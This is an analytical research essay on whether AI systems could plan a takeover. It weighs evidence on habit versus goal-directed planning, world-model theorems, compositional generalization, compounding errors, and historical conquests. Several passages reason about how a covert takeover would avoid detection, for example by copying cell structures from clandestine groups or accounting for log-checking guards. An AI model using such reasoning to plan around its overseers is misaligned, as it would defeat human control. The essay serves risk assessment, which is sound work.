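1. Train an agent by reward to give particular responses to particular cues. Give one copy brief training and an otherwise identical copy long training.
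2. Make one outcome worthless, by announcing the change to the agent or by quietly cutting the reward to nothing in a phase of its own.
3. Test both copies without feedback, so that the test teaches them nothing.
4. Check whether each copy still knows which response earns which outcome.
5. Silence the internal pathway that links cues directly to responses, and see whether sensitivity to the outcome returns.

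If habit is the cause, only the copy with long training should keep responding for the worthless outcome. That copy should still predict correctly what each response earns, and silencing the pathway should stop it from responding. If weak goal-directed control is the cause, both copies should keep responding and predict outcomes poorly, and silencing the pathway should not help.

The proposal also includes an untrained copy that reads an account of the training. If that copy behaves the same way, the result may come from reading about the situation rather than from a habit that training produced. The fifth step would be the most informative because it changes the network without changing the text the agent reads. But it requires researchers to find separate habit and planning components inside the agent, and these may not exist.

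### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Other researchers have already tested language models for what they call goal-directedness, though they do not all mean the same thing by it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, mean how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their measure is

GD = (actual score − random score) / (best score with the model's abilities − random score)

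In one task the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, chosen from a simulated set of up to five. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure each any number of times, with a typical error of 10 percent. With five blocks, picking two at random gives an average tower of 15 centimetres, and picking the tallest two gives an average of 17.5. A model that could measure perfectly but averaged 16.5 would score (16.5 − 15)/(17.5 − 15), or 0.6. To estimate the best score a real model could reach, the researchers asked it only to find the height of a block, then simulated the towers it would build if it measured that well throughout.

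They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring block heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, and may have been using their full abilities. Telling a model to try hard helped only a little.

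Gemini stated a relevant consequence and did not act on it, a gap that Carlsmith's definition of planning is meant to exclude. But developers also train models to finish quickly, so Gemini may have been serving that goal too. A high score would not prove planning either, because a model could earn one with a fixed routine of measuring every block ten times. These models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

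Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closer to testing for habit. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate mazes shown to it in full as text. It chose an optimal move 97 percent of the time on grids 7 squares wide, and 79 percent on grids 15 squares wide. In one version a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key.

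Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. If so, the behavior resembles a habit that persists after its reward is gone. But the experiment is not a true devaluation test, because nobody first trained the model to collect keys in these mazes. The model left the key alone in the other 83 percent of runs.

The same researchers looked for a world model in the network's internal activity by training small programs, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from it. The better kind of probe identified around 70 percent of the squares correctly. More than half of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the reconstructed maze, so many of its mistakes may have been sensible moves based on an inaccurate picture of the maze. Another probe predicted the model's next five moves exactly in 7.3 percent of cases, against 0.1 percent for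 random guesses. Random guessing is a weak baseline, since a route often runs straight for several squares. The researchers also could not change the model's moves by altering single layers at the points where the probes read the maze, so it is uncertain whether the model uses this information to choose its moves.

### What a pass would prove

Passing a devaluation test would show that an agent's actions depend on the value of their outcomes, which would count against describing it as a bundle of learned habits. But the test changes only the value of a reward in a familiar setting. Someone planning a takeover would instead know what they wanted but not what their actions would lead to.

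A test closer to the skeptic's third premise would change how one step leads to the next, as the locked tray does, and would require the agent to work out the result before acting. But one success in a small world would still be weak evidence about a plan with dozens of steps. Success at a wide range of new goals would be better evidence, and a theorem on general agents covers what such success implies about having a world model.

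## What success on new goals implies about a model of the world

An agent that does well at almost any goal in its environment must have learned how that environment responds to its actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple class of environments. The result resembles the skeptic's third premise, that success far from precedent requires simulation, but is weaker in ways that matter for a takeover.

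### The theorem

The theorem's environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions to choose from in each. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent is a policy, and Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how it works inside.

A goal is a chain of sub-goals, or a choice between several chains. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a broken machine, through a series of steps that all have to work, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain. The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent's chance of success on every goal up to depth n is at least 90 percent of the best achievable chance.

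According to the theorem, the choices of such an agent are enough to estimate every P in the environment, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

A full set of these estimates is a world model. Some values of the bound are:

| Probability of the outcome (P) | Failure rate (δ) | Largest error at n = 51 | Largest error at n = 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
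| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.0105 |

Even an agent that usually fails needs a good model if its goals are long enough. With a failure rate of 0.9 and P = 0.5, the error falls to about 0.05 once the goals reach a depth of 1,801.

For the rare event in the bottom row, however, the permitted error is about twice the probability at n = 51 and still slightly larger than the probability at n = 201. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible. That mistake could end a takeover attempt if, for example, the planner ignored a guard who checks the logs one night in a hundred.

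### How choices reveal a probability

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, a machine might drop a ball on only some pulls of its handle. An experimenter who knows nothing about the machine asks an agent either to press a red button and then get a ball on at most r of the next ten pulls, or to press a blue button and then get a ball on more than r of them. The agent cannot influence whether a ball drops, so its only decision is which button to press, and it does best by choosing the one that matches the likelier result.

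Suppose the true chance of a ball is 0.3. When r is 2, the chance of at most two balls is 38 percent and the chance of more is 62 percent, so a good agent presses blue. When r is 3, the chances are 65 and 35 percent, so it presses red. The experimenter can tell from the switch between 2 and 3 that a ball drops on about 3 pulls in 10. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to make these choices, because pressing red when r is 2 would give it only about 62 percent of the best available chance. A higher δ loosens the bound because a less reliable agent might switch too early or too late, while more pulls tighten the bound.

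Richens and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm that recovers every transition probability, even if the agent is competent at only a small selection of the possible goals. They tried a simplified version on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the recovered models still had a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

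### A model that nobody has to run

The skeptic's third premise is about how a system chooses, whereas the theorem is about what information its choices contain. A printed tide table contains enough information to work out the length of the lunar cycle, but a sailor can look up the time of high water without simulating anything. Likewise, a policy could contain a complete world model while the agent only looks up its next action. Richens and colleagues are clear that they prove the policy contains the model, not that the agent plans with it.

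The theorem weakens LeCun's complaint that language-model agents cannot predict the effects of their actions because they map states directly to actions. An agent built that way can meet the theorem's conditions, and if it does, it has learned those effects.

In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models by reward on household chores and online shopping, both simulated in text, and also trained them to predict what the environment would show after each action. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the extra training raised success from 70.0 to 77.9 percent on the chores and from 60.6 to 68.6 percent on the shopping. Once trained, the model chose each action without writing out imagined results or calling a simulator. It chose better because it had already learned about consequences during training. The experiment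 does not rule out that the network still makes some hidden prediction as it chooses.

The theorem also concerns competence across many goals, while a takeover is a single goal that a fixed list of instructions might achieve. Such a list would not help answer the experimenter's other questions, so its success would not be evidence of a world model. A critic of the third premise can therefore accept the theorem and argue that a takeover needs one good plan rather than general competence. But the systems that worry Carlsmith are good at many things, and if the theorem's conditions hold, a system with that breadth must have a world model.

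Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not know any of the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is most likely to bring the result it wants. A courier who knows that road A is clear more often than road B can choose between them without knowing whether A is clear nine times in ten or one time in ten. But if her route needs ten such roads in a row, she has a 35 percent chance of getting through in the first case and almost none in the second, so she would need to know which case applies before deciding whether to send the parcel by train. A system that receives its sub-goals one at a time from somebody else could therefore do its part well without a world model, though whoever sets the sub-goals might need one.

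### Steps that nobody can take twice

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from every state to every other. The proof relies on the agent returning to the same handle and pulling it again under the same conditions. A takeover is irreversible by definition, so the agent can't go back and try again. Nor can it try again if it is caught and its owners shut it down for good. Opponents who learn from each attempt also change the probabilities for the next one.

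For plans like these, the theorem neither proves the third premise nor gives a reason to reject it. Richens and colleagues conjecture that the requirements are probably stricter in realistic environments. They also note, in the skeptic's favour, that where learning an accurate model is infeasible, no agent is guaranteed to succeed at long tasks. An agent there will have to learn as it acts, no faster than the results of its actions appear.

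*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random. The extended version requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that picked its button by tossing a coin would still get at least half of the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. The bound is also looser, at about 0.08 instead of 0.05 for P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 201.

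The part about hidden states is less impressive than it sounds, because the goals still refer to the true state of the world, and an agent can reach one without knowing that it has. After the first button press, the agent has unlimited time, so it can do no worse by moving at random until the right state comes up. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the result false, and a plan that has to finish before anyone notices has such a penalty.

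Goyal and Yadav reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. (A POMDP is an environment whose state is partly hidden.) They assume that an experimenter can reset the environment and return the agent to the same situation, at least approximately, to query it again. That assumption is reasonable for a game or a laboratory, but not for a real attack, which nobody can reset.

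### New goals and changed worlds

Reaching a new goal in a familiar environment is easier than coping when the environment changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that keeps doing well under a large set of such changes must have learned an approximate model of cause and effect.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. The difference appears when events happen together. Suppose that whenever someone opens a certain door, an alarm sounds and the lights go out at the same instant. To reach any goal in that building, an agent needs to know that both will happen, but not why. Then an electrician disconnects the alarm. The lights will now stay on if the alarm was switching them off, but they will still go out if the loss of power was setting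 off the alarm. An agent that knew only that the two happened together cannot predict which.

The 2024 theorem fits the skeptic's case better than the later theorem does, because a takeover would change the environment as it unfolded. But the 2024 theorem concerns success under many changes, and an agent might succeed under a single change by luck.

### Seeing and doing

The skeptic's best theoretical argument is that a language model cannot get this causal knowledge from text. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) sorts questions into three layers: seeing (what tends to go with what), doing (what would follow from an action) and imagining (what would have happened if somebody had acted differently). Its causal hierarchy theorem states that data from one layer almost never settle the questions of a higher layer. "Almost never"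 is meant in an exact mathematical sense. Exceptions exist, but they are as rare among all possible sets of causal mechanisms as the points on a given line are among all the points on a page.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the gap between layers with an invented drug. In the records, the survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who took the drug than among those who did not. Yet 25 percent of patients would survive if doctors gave it to everyone, compared with 40 percent if they gave it to no one. The drug looks good in the records because the doctors chose the patients it could help. Someone with only the records could not distinguish it from a drug that raises survival by 43 points.

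*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal et al., 2026) applies the same distinction to language models, which it describes as learning correlations from a fixed body of text. On that view, a system that planned a takeover from history books and news reports would be like a doctor who prescribed the drug to everyone.

But the theorem is about data with no causal information in them, and text contains a great deal. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that training text describes actions and their consequences at length. A published drug trial, for example, reports what happened when doctors assigned a treatment at random, so even someone who only reads it gets evidence about the treatment's effect. Bareinboim and colleagues also show that partial knowledge of what causes what can be enough to work out an action's effect from observations.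 They class reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and sees the results, as doing rather than observing, and developers now train language models that way too. These replies refute the claim that language models can know nothing about the effects of actions, but they give less reason to think a model could predict the effects of a takeover, because no one has ever run a trial of one.

A system may also learn how to experiment by watching or reading about others. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) is the fullest statement of this reply. It reports that agents trained only on passive data can learn strategies for finding out what causes what, and can use them later when they can act, particularly if the data include explanations. This is compatible with the hierarchy theorem, since the system gets the missing evidence by acting. The researchers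 leave open whether this would work outside their simplified settings, and they expect systems trained by acting to be more robust. The strategies also require the freedom to change something and watch what happens, which a planner with only one attempt may not have.

### Language models as simulators

Experiments can test the fourth premise, that current systems cannot simulate well enough. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes two language models built to predict what a computer environment will do next. They learned from more than 10 million records of interactions in seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, web browsers and Android phones. In one example, an agent runs a Python script, and the model infers from the size of the data that the script will run out of memory, then predicts the error message.

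The Qwen Team tested its models on records of five leading AI models working on nine established benchmarks, comparing each prediction with what had happened. It reports that its models predicted significantly better than existing frontier models, and that agents gained more when they trained partly in simulated environments than when they trained only in real ones. These are a developer's claims about its own product, but they concern the kind of environment in which a cyberattack would take place. One stated reason for building such a simulator is to cover work that cannot be tried for real because it is irreversible.

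Predicting one step is easier than keeping track of a situation over many steps. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) tested how much language models can keep track of. In their main puzzle, an agent has up to 40 steps to move objects between rooms and containers in a required order. They varied the number of rooms, containers and objects, and ran the agent 100 times at each setting. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, solved every puzzle with 5 things to track and none with 20 or more. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, could track somewhat more, and its success rate fell most near 20.

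The agent updated a written description of the world after every step, and Song and Cai compared this description with the actual state in failed runs near the drop, in the puzzle and in two other environments. In 71 to 78 percent of those runs, the description went badly wrong before the agent made its first invalid move, typically two steps earlier. In nearly all the others, both happened at the same step. The agents were mostly choosing actions that would have made sense if their descriptions had still been accurate.

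A sudden drop is worse for a planner than the steady build-up of errors in the earlier fifty-step plan. When errors build up steadily, a planner can use results on short tasks to roughly estimate the chances on longer ones. But if an agent succeeds every time with 5 things to track and fails every time with 20, its results with 5 can't be used to predict the failure. Song and Cai chose their main puzzle partly because pilot runs on it had shown a drop of at least 20 percentage points, so this selection may exaggerate how abrupt the failure is. The two models are also far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, though Song and Cai report that stronger models still fail suddenly, only later.

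An agent can avoid some of this by handing the tracking to a program. Alaswad and colleagues invented a game called FLUX, wrote its rules in ordinary language, and had them converted into a program that computes each new state exactly. Agents trained inside the program won about 79 percent of their games. Language models that played from the text won about 11 percent, and their mistakes included making illegal moves and losing track of the game. The comparison is uneven because only the trained agents had practised. GPT-6 Astra has since written programs of this kind for itself, as it did for the maze with moving patrols, so poor results from models that track everything in text may underestimate what a current system can do with code.

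Writing such a program requires knowing the rules. Manuals and source code describe much of a computer network's behaviour, but not how a regulator or a rival will behave. These experiments did not test whether the models could predict the actions of people who were trying to stop them.

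## Combining familiar skills into unfamiliar plans

A system needs less foresight if it already knows how to carry out every step of a plan and only the combination is new. For example, a burglar who has never robbed a museum may have plenty of experience picking locks and selling stolen paintings. Researchers call the ability to handle new combinations of separately learned parts compositional generalization. If language models have enough of it, learned habits can work in situations very unlike the ones they were learned in, contrary to the skeptic's second premise.

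### Eight trillion sets of skills

Simple counting suggests that language models have some of this ability. There are

1000! / (5! × 995!) ≈ 8.25 × 10^12

ways to choose five skills from a list of 1,000. Nobody has written enough text to illustrate all eight trillion. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, estimate that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, contains at most 50 billion sentences. Even if every sentence illustrated a different set of five skills, the collection would cover only 0.6 percent of the sets. A model that can handle 10 percent of them must have learned to handle most of those without an example.

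Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, turned this argument into a mathematical account of how models improve as they grow. They treat each short piece of text as the product of a few skills drawn at random, and measure competence at a set of skills by a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about text that requires all of them. They take as given the observed rate at which prediction errors fall in larger models, and prove that competence at sets of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. The assumption that skills are drawn at random is doubtful, because skills cluster in real writing. Someone explaining how to bleed a radiator rarely makes a legal argument in the same paragraph. A model therefore gets less practice at unusual combinations than the theory assumes.

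Yu and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, tested models directly. They listed 101 skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and dueling. They then asked each model to write a few sentences about a random topic, using a random set of the skills. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, earned full marks on 94 percent of sets of two skills, 52 percent of sets of four and 29 percent of sets of six. Those scores count the best of three attempts, and GPT-4 itself graded them.

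A stricter version left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the answer mentioned by name. GPT-4's score on sets of six skills fell to 8 percent. But Yu and colleagues calculated that RedPajama would contain examples of at most 0.1 percent of those combinations, so nearly all the combinations GPT-4 handled successfully were probably new to it. The calculation assumes that skills occur independently, which they checked only for pairs, and it uses RedPajama as a stand-in for GPT-4's training text, which is secret.

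This is good evidence that even a model from 2023 could do more than repeat combinations it had read. It is weaker evidence about plans, because a bad step in a plan can ruin everything after it, while the skills in these answers mostly don't depend on each other. For example, a clumsy metaphor does not spoil the red herring in the next sentence.

### Early work on linked steps

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni showed in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017) that the neural networks of that time were bad at combining what they knew. In their test, called SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that the networks were almost perfect when the test commands were a random sample of all the commands, but did very poorly when the commands required longer sequences of actions or a new use of a word they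 had learned in isolation.

During training, the networks saw "walk", "run" and "look" in many kinds of command, but "jump" only in the most basic one, so they never saw "jump twice". A person who learns that "dax" is a verb can understand "dax twice" immediately. The networks failed to do the same with "jump", which *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes to their memorising real patterns in the training set.

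Lake and Baroni reported in 2023 that a network could learn to combine words systematically if it was trained on many small problems that each required this. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) described an experiment with a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. After training on 30 to 100 combinations of functions, it handled 3,125 new combinations almost perfectly, provided that it wrote out its steps. An older type of network failed in the same set-up, as did a transformer trained only on single functions.

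Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *Faith and Fate* (2023). They tested transformers on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem, and found that performance can fall as a problem requires more linked steps. They also derived mathematically how errors accumulate as a calculation uses more steps, whether in sequence or in parallel. These results no longer describe what leading models can do, but later experiments have confirmed that practising single steps prepares models poorly for linking them.

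### Whether reward teaches composition or sharpens it

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds to a language model. Some think that rewarding correct answers only makes a model more likely to use abilities it already had. The main evidence is that the rewarded model's advantage over the original shrinks when both get many attempts at each problem.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that a model can learn something new from reward. They first taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of letters, then rewarded it for solving problems in which one function's output becomes another's input. The model learned combinations it had never practised, including longer chains than any in its reward training. The skill also carried over to a different task in which the model knew the single steps but had not practised linking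 them. Training the model to predict the text of the same data produced none of these gains. In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues explain that the rewarded problems had to involve combining functions, because a model rewarded only for single functions became excellent at those but still failed to combine them.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman got a different result in *Select and Improve* (2026). They gave a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, arithmetic problems in an invented number system. The model first imitated worked examples, then trained by reward on problems with three to five linked parts. Reward training improved the model substantially when the worked examples included problems with two linked parts, but brought no improvement when the examples taught the same single skills without ever linking them.

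Another of their experiments shows how sharpening can look like a new ability. Some problems were easier to solve by working forwards and others by working backwards. A model that had seen both methods used at random scored 47.0 percent on problems of six to nine steps. Reward training raised its score to 95.7 percent, largely because the model learned which method suited which problem. Models that had seen only one method never discovered the other, and ended at 50.8 and 58.3 percent.

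*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) may explain the disagreement. Reward can reinforce only behaviour that a model already produces some of the time, so it can improve a model's performance on linked problems only if the model sometimes gets them right. Nobody has tested whether this is why the two groups got different results.

Kong and colleagues also measured how much the type of practice matters. Using 24 string functions and 10 ways of passing results between them, they trained a model on worked three-step chains and tested it on new four-step chains.

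| Training | Success on new four-step chains |
|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 4.8% |
| Worked examples, then reward on single steps | 14.8% |
| Worked examples, then reward on three-step chains | 42.6% |

Practising chains of steps worked far better than practising single steps, but having practised a particular combination still helped. In a related experiment, the model solved 98 percent of the three-step combinations it had practised and 55 percent of those it had not.

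He, Li and colleagues (2026) report the same asymmetry in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They rewarded three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for inserting and deleting items in data structures such as lists and search trees. Training on single operations helped little or not at all with sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, whereas training on sequences also maintained or improved performance on single operations. A pilot test in which a model had to call several software tools showed the same pattern.

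How well a model combines skills also depends on the kind of combination. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that a model rewarded for two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69 percent on each, but improved much less reliably on problems that needed both. Several of the same researchers then found much better transfer in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), where the model wrote programs to simulate bouncing objects. They suggest that combining skills in code often means merging modules, whereas the mathematics required new reasoning steps. In both projects, success stayed near zero when a problem needed a qualitatively new approach. If their explanation is right, a cyberattack assembled from known tools would be easier for a model to compose than a plan that needs a new idea to connect its parts.

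These experiments are better evidence of how composition develops than of how much of it leading models have. Large commercial models are far bigger than the models tested, and they have been trained on many accounts of multi-step work, not just on single steps. After the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores, it is no longer plausible that leading systems are completely unable to combine what they know.

### Errors that multiply

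Even a system that links steps well will sometimes make a mistake, and each step's chance of success multiplies with the others, as in the earlier fifty-step plan. If 32 independent steps each have a 95 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is only 19 percent (0.95^32).

| Success rate per step | 8 steps | 32 steps | 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | 19% | 0.1% |
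| 99% | 92% | 72% | 28% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 88% |

To complete a 32-step plan nine times in ten, a system must succeed at each step about 99.7 percent of the time, unless it can notice a failed step and repeat it. Small gains in reliability therefore make long plans feasible quite suddenly. A rise from 95 to 99.9 percent per step would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it would raise the chance of completing a 128-step plan without retries from about 0.1 percent to about 88 percent.

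Assuming that steps fail independently can make the estimate of a plan's success rate too low or too high. If a single misjudgement, such as a wrong belief about the target's security, causes all the failures, they occur together, and the 32-step plan could succeed as often as 95 percent of the time. If the failures happen on different attempts, the plan could fail every time, even though each step still works 95 percent of the time.

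He and colleagues prove a bound that does not need independence:

chance of failure ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single steps during practice. C is the largest value, across all situations, of the number of times a situation should come up in one whole task divided by its share of the practice. C is normally at least as large as the number of steps, and it can be much larger. For example, if a system has practised 1,000 situations equally often and handles 999 of them correctly, its error rate is 0.1 percent. But if every real plan passes through the one remaining situation, C is at least 1,000 and the system can fail every time. A system with an excellent record on separate skills can therefore still fail completely on a plan that depends on a skill it rarely practised.

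### A house move and a hospital

Some plans tolerate errors because their steps hardly affect one another. Moving house might involve 32 tasks, such as hiring a van, redirecting the post and registering with a doctor. If each has a 95 percent chance of going right, one or two will probably go wrong, but the family will still be living in the new house, even if perhaps it has no broadband. The few interactions between tasks are well known. For example, someone has to empty the freezer before the electricity is turned off. A person who can do each task and has a checklist can manage a move unlike any she has made before.

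Reorganising a hospital during an epidemic also consists of familiar steps. Managers know how to open an isolation ward, send home staff who may be infected, and discharge recovering patients early. Each measure is sensible by itself, but the isolation ward needs extra nurses just when the exposed nurses are going home. Early discharge frees beds, but if the patients carry the infection into care homes, residents there may soon need those beds. A manager who responds to each problem with the measure that worked last time could leave the hospital worse off than if she had done nothing.

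Longer plans have more room for such clashes. A plan with 32 steps has 496 pairs of steps. If each pair independently has a 1 in 100 chance of a hidden harmful interaction, the plan has only a 0.7 percent chance of having none (0.99^496). At 1 in 1,000, the chance is 61 percent. These odds are invented, but they show why a planner can judge every step correctly and still miss a problem with the plan as a whole.

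He and colleagues found that a milder form of interaction is already hard for small models. In their most difficult task, a calculation splits into branches whose results the model later has to find and combine correctly, and no step undoes another. The models got nearly every individual step right, but those trained only on individual steps soon fell to almost zero on the whole task as the problems grew. Training on whole tasks helped a great deal, though accuracy still dropped sharply on larger problems.

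### Finding a clash in advance

A planner might catch the nursing problem without imagining a day on the ward. It could list what each step needs and changes, then compare the lists. The isolation ward needs nurses and the infection rule removes them, so the comparison would reveal the clash. A list of what a step changes is still a simple world model, and comparing the lists before trying a new plan is a crude form of counterfactual simulation. The skeptic is therefore right that finding an unfamiliar clash takes some prediction, although the prediction may be much simpler than the word "simulation" suggests.

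A planner can instead know about the clash from experience. A manager who has once seen an isolation ward take nurses away from the rest of a hospital does not need to work it out again. Kong and colleagues prove a version of this for their model of reasoning. They show that known parts fit together in a new task, even when the whole arrangement is new, if training included a compatible example of every local connection the task requires.

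The counting argument again supports the skeptic's critics. A thousand skills make eight trillion sets of five, but only 499,500 pairs and 166 million sets of three. A collection of 50 billion sentences could illustrate every pair 100,000 times and every set of three 300 times. A system could therefore have read about almost every way two steps of a plan might interfere, even if nobody has ever described the whole plan.

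The skeptic has two good replies. First, people write about some pairs of steps more than others, and least about the steps of a secret plan. Second, some conflicts appear only when many steps are combined. A hospital might staff two new wards with nurses from surgery without trouble, but have to stop operations when it staffs a third the same way. Experience with pairs of steps would not reveal this problem, so a system would have to add up the nurses before acting.

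### How tightly a takeover holds together

A planner can combine familiar skills into an unprecedented plan without simulating its consequences if the plan's parts interact weakly, or in ways that people have already described. People still disagree about how strongly the steps of a takeover would affect one another.

Many of the steps look separable except for the need for secrecy. Renting computers has little effect on whether a persuasive message works, but investigators who discover one step may look for the rest. One failed step in a covert plan can therefore make all the others fail too, unlike in a house move, where only that task fails.

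A planner can reduce this risk by choosing a plan with fewer connections between its parts. Clandestine groups divide themselves into cells so that one arrest does not expose everyone, and a system could copy that structure from human accounts without simulating anything. But to take over, the plotters eventually have to combine money, access and influence and hold them against the rest of society, and the small models in He and colleagues' experiments did worst at combining separate results. A large attack does not have to include this step. Somebody who tries to break into 1,000 unrelated companies does not have to coordinate the attempts, and can do serious damage even if 900 of them fail.

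## Conquests, coups and company takeovers, step by step

Small groups have several times taken control of much larger societies. Breaking each takeover into steps shows which steps had precedents and where the leaders had to work out something new.

In a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Daniel Kokotajlo used three conquests to argue that an AI might not need an overwhelming advantage to take over the world. He warned readers that he was not a historian.

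### Three conquerors in one generation

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. A little over two years later he had conquered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, which had more than 200,000 people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor, Atahualpa. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could control the trade there.

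Kokotajlo argues that all three held a tiny share of the region's resources, had a lot to learn about it after they arrived, and quarrelled with their own side. Their weapons were better, but in his view not by enough to explain the results. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He thinks the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, thanks to their experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports and building forts around Africa.

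Kokotajlo may underrate the weapons, because no army in the Americas had ever faced horses or steel swords. But if he is right about experience, his explanation partly helps the skeptic, since it means the conquerors won because they had precedents that their opponents lacked. Kokotajlo recognises that the comparison with AI is weak here, because presumably no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but he writes that greater intelligence might bring the same benefits. Much of the skeptic's disagreement is about whether intelligence can replace experience.

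### Mexico and Peru

Cortés had spent more than a decade in the Caribbean before he reached Mexico. *The Conquest of the Americas (Fifteenth and Sixteenth Centuries)* describes him as a farmer, miner and notary who joined the Spanish campaign in Cuba in 1511. Most of what he and Pizarro did later had a precedent on the islands or around Panama.

| Case | Step | Precedent | What the leader had to judge |
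|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Cortés escapes the authority of Cuba's governor by founding a town whose council elects him commander | Settlers at Darién, near Panama, had got rid of a commander this way in 1510 | Whether the Crown would forgive him if he won |
| Mexico | He finds interpreters and local allies | Common practice in earlier Spanish conquests | Which of the Aztecs' subjects and enemies would fight |
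| Mexico | He takes the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage | Spaniards had seized chiefs on Hispaniola since the 1490s | How a large empire would behave while its ruler was a prisoner |
| Mexico | He defeats a Spanish force that has come to arrest him, and recruits the survivors | Surprise attacks, and earlier feuds between Spaniards | Whether the beaten men would follow him |
| Mexico | He besieges the island capital with allied warriors and 13 boats | European sieges and naval warfare | How to cut off a city in a lake |
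| Peru | Pizarro gets close to Atahualpa by promising peace | Cortés had posed as a royal envoy | Whether an emperor with an army would fear 168 men |
| Peru | He ambushes Atahualpa and takes him hostage | Mexico, and the seizure of chiefs around Panama | Whether the Inca army would attack or hold back |
| Peru | He executes Atahualpa and rules through puppet emperors | Spaniards had governed through local lords before | Which Inca nobles would cooperate |

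The entries in the last column are mostly about how particular people would react. Cortés got much of that information after he landed. The Tabascans, whom he had defeated on the coast, gave the Spaniards twenty enslaved women. One of them, La Malinche, spoke Mayan and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. A Spaniard who had been shipwrecked in the region could translate the Mayan. La Malinche told Cortés about the empire's politics and warned him of a planned attack in Cholula. Cortés could not have foreseen meeting her, but he recognised her value when he heard her speaking Nahuatl.

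Cortés also learned from failure. In 1520 the Spaniards had to flee Tenochtitlan at night and lost many men. After fighting their way out along a causeway, they could easily see that they should control the water on both sides. Experience had shown Cortés the problem, although the boats were still a new answer to local conditions.

The disaster of 1520 also shows how a familiar step can go wrong. At Cholula in 1519, Cortés had responded to the planned attack with a massacre, and he then entered the capital peacefully. The following spring he left his deputy, Pedro de Alvarado, in the capital with no more than 120 men. Alvarado massacred Aztec nobles at a religious festival, and the city rose against him. His motive is uncertain. He may have feared a revolt, and he may have expected terror to work as it had at Cholula. But the Spaniards could move on after the massacre at Cholula, whereas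 Alvarado was trapped on an island among people he had just enraged.

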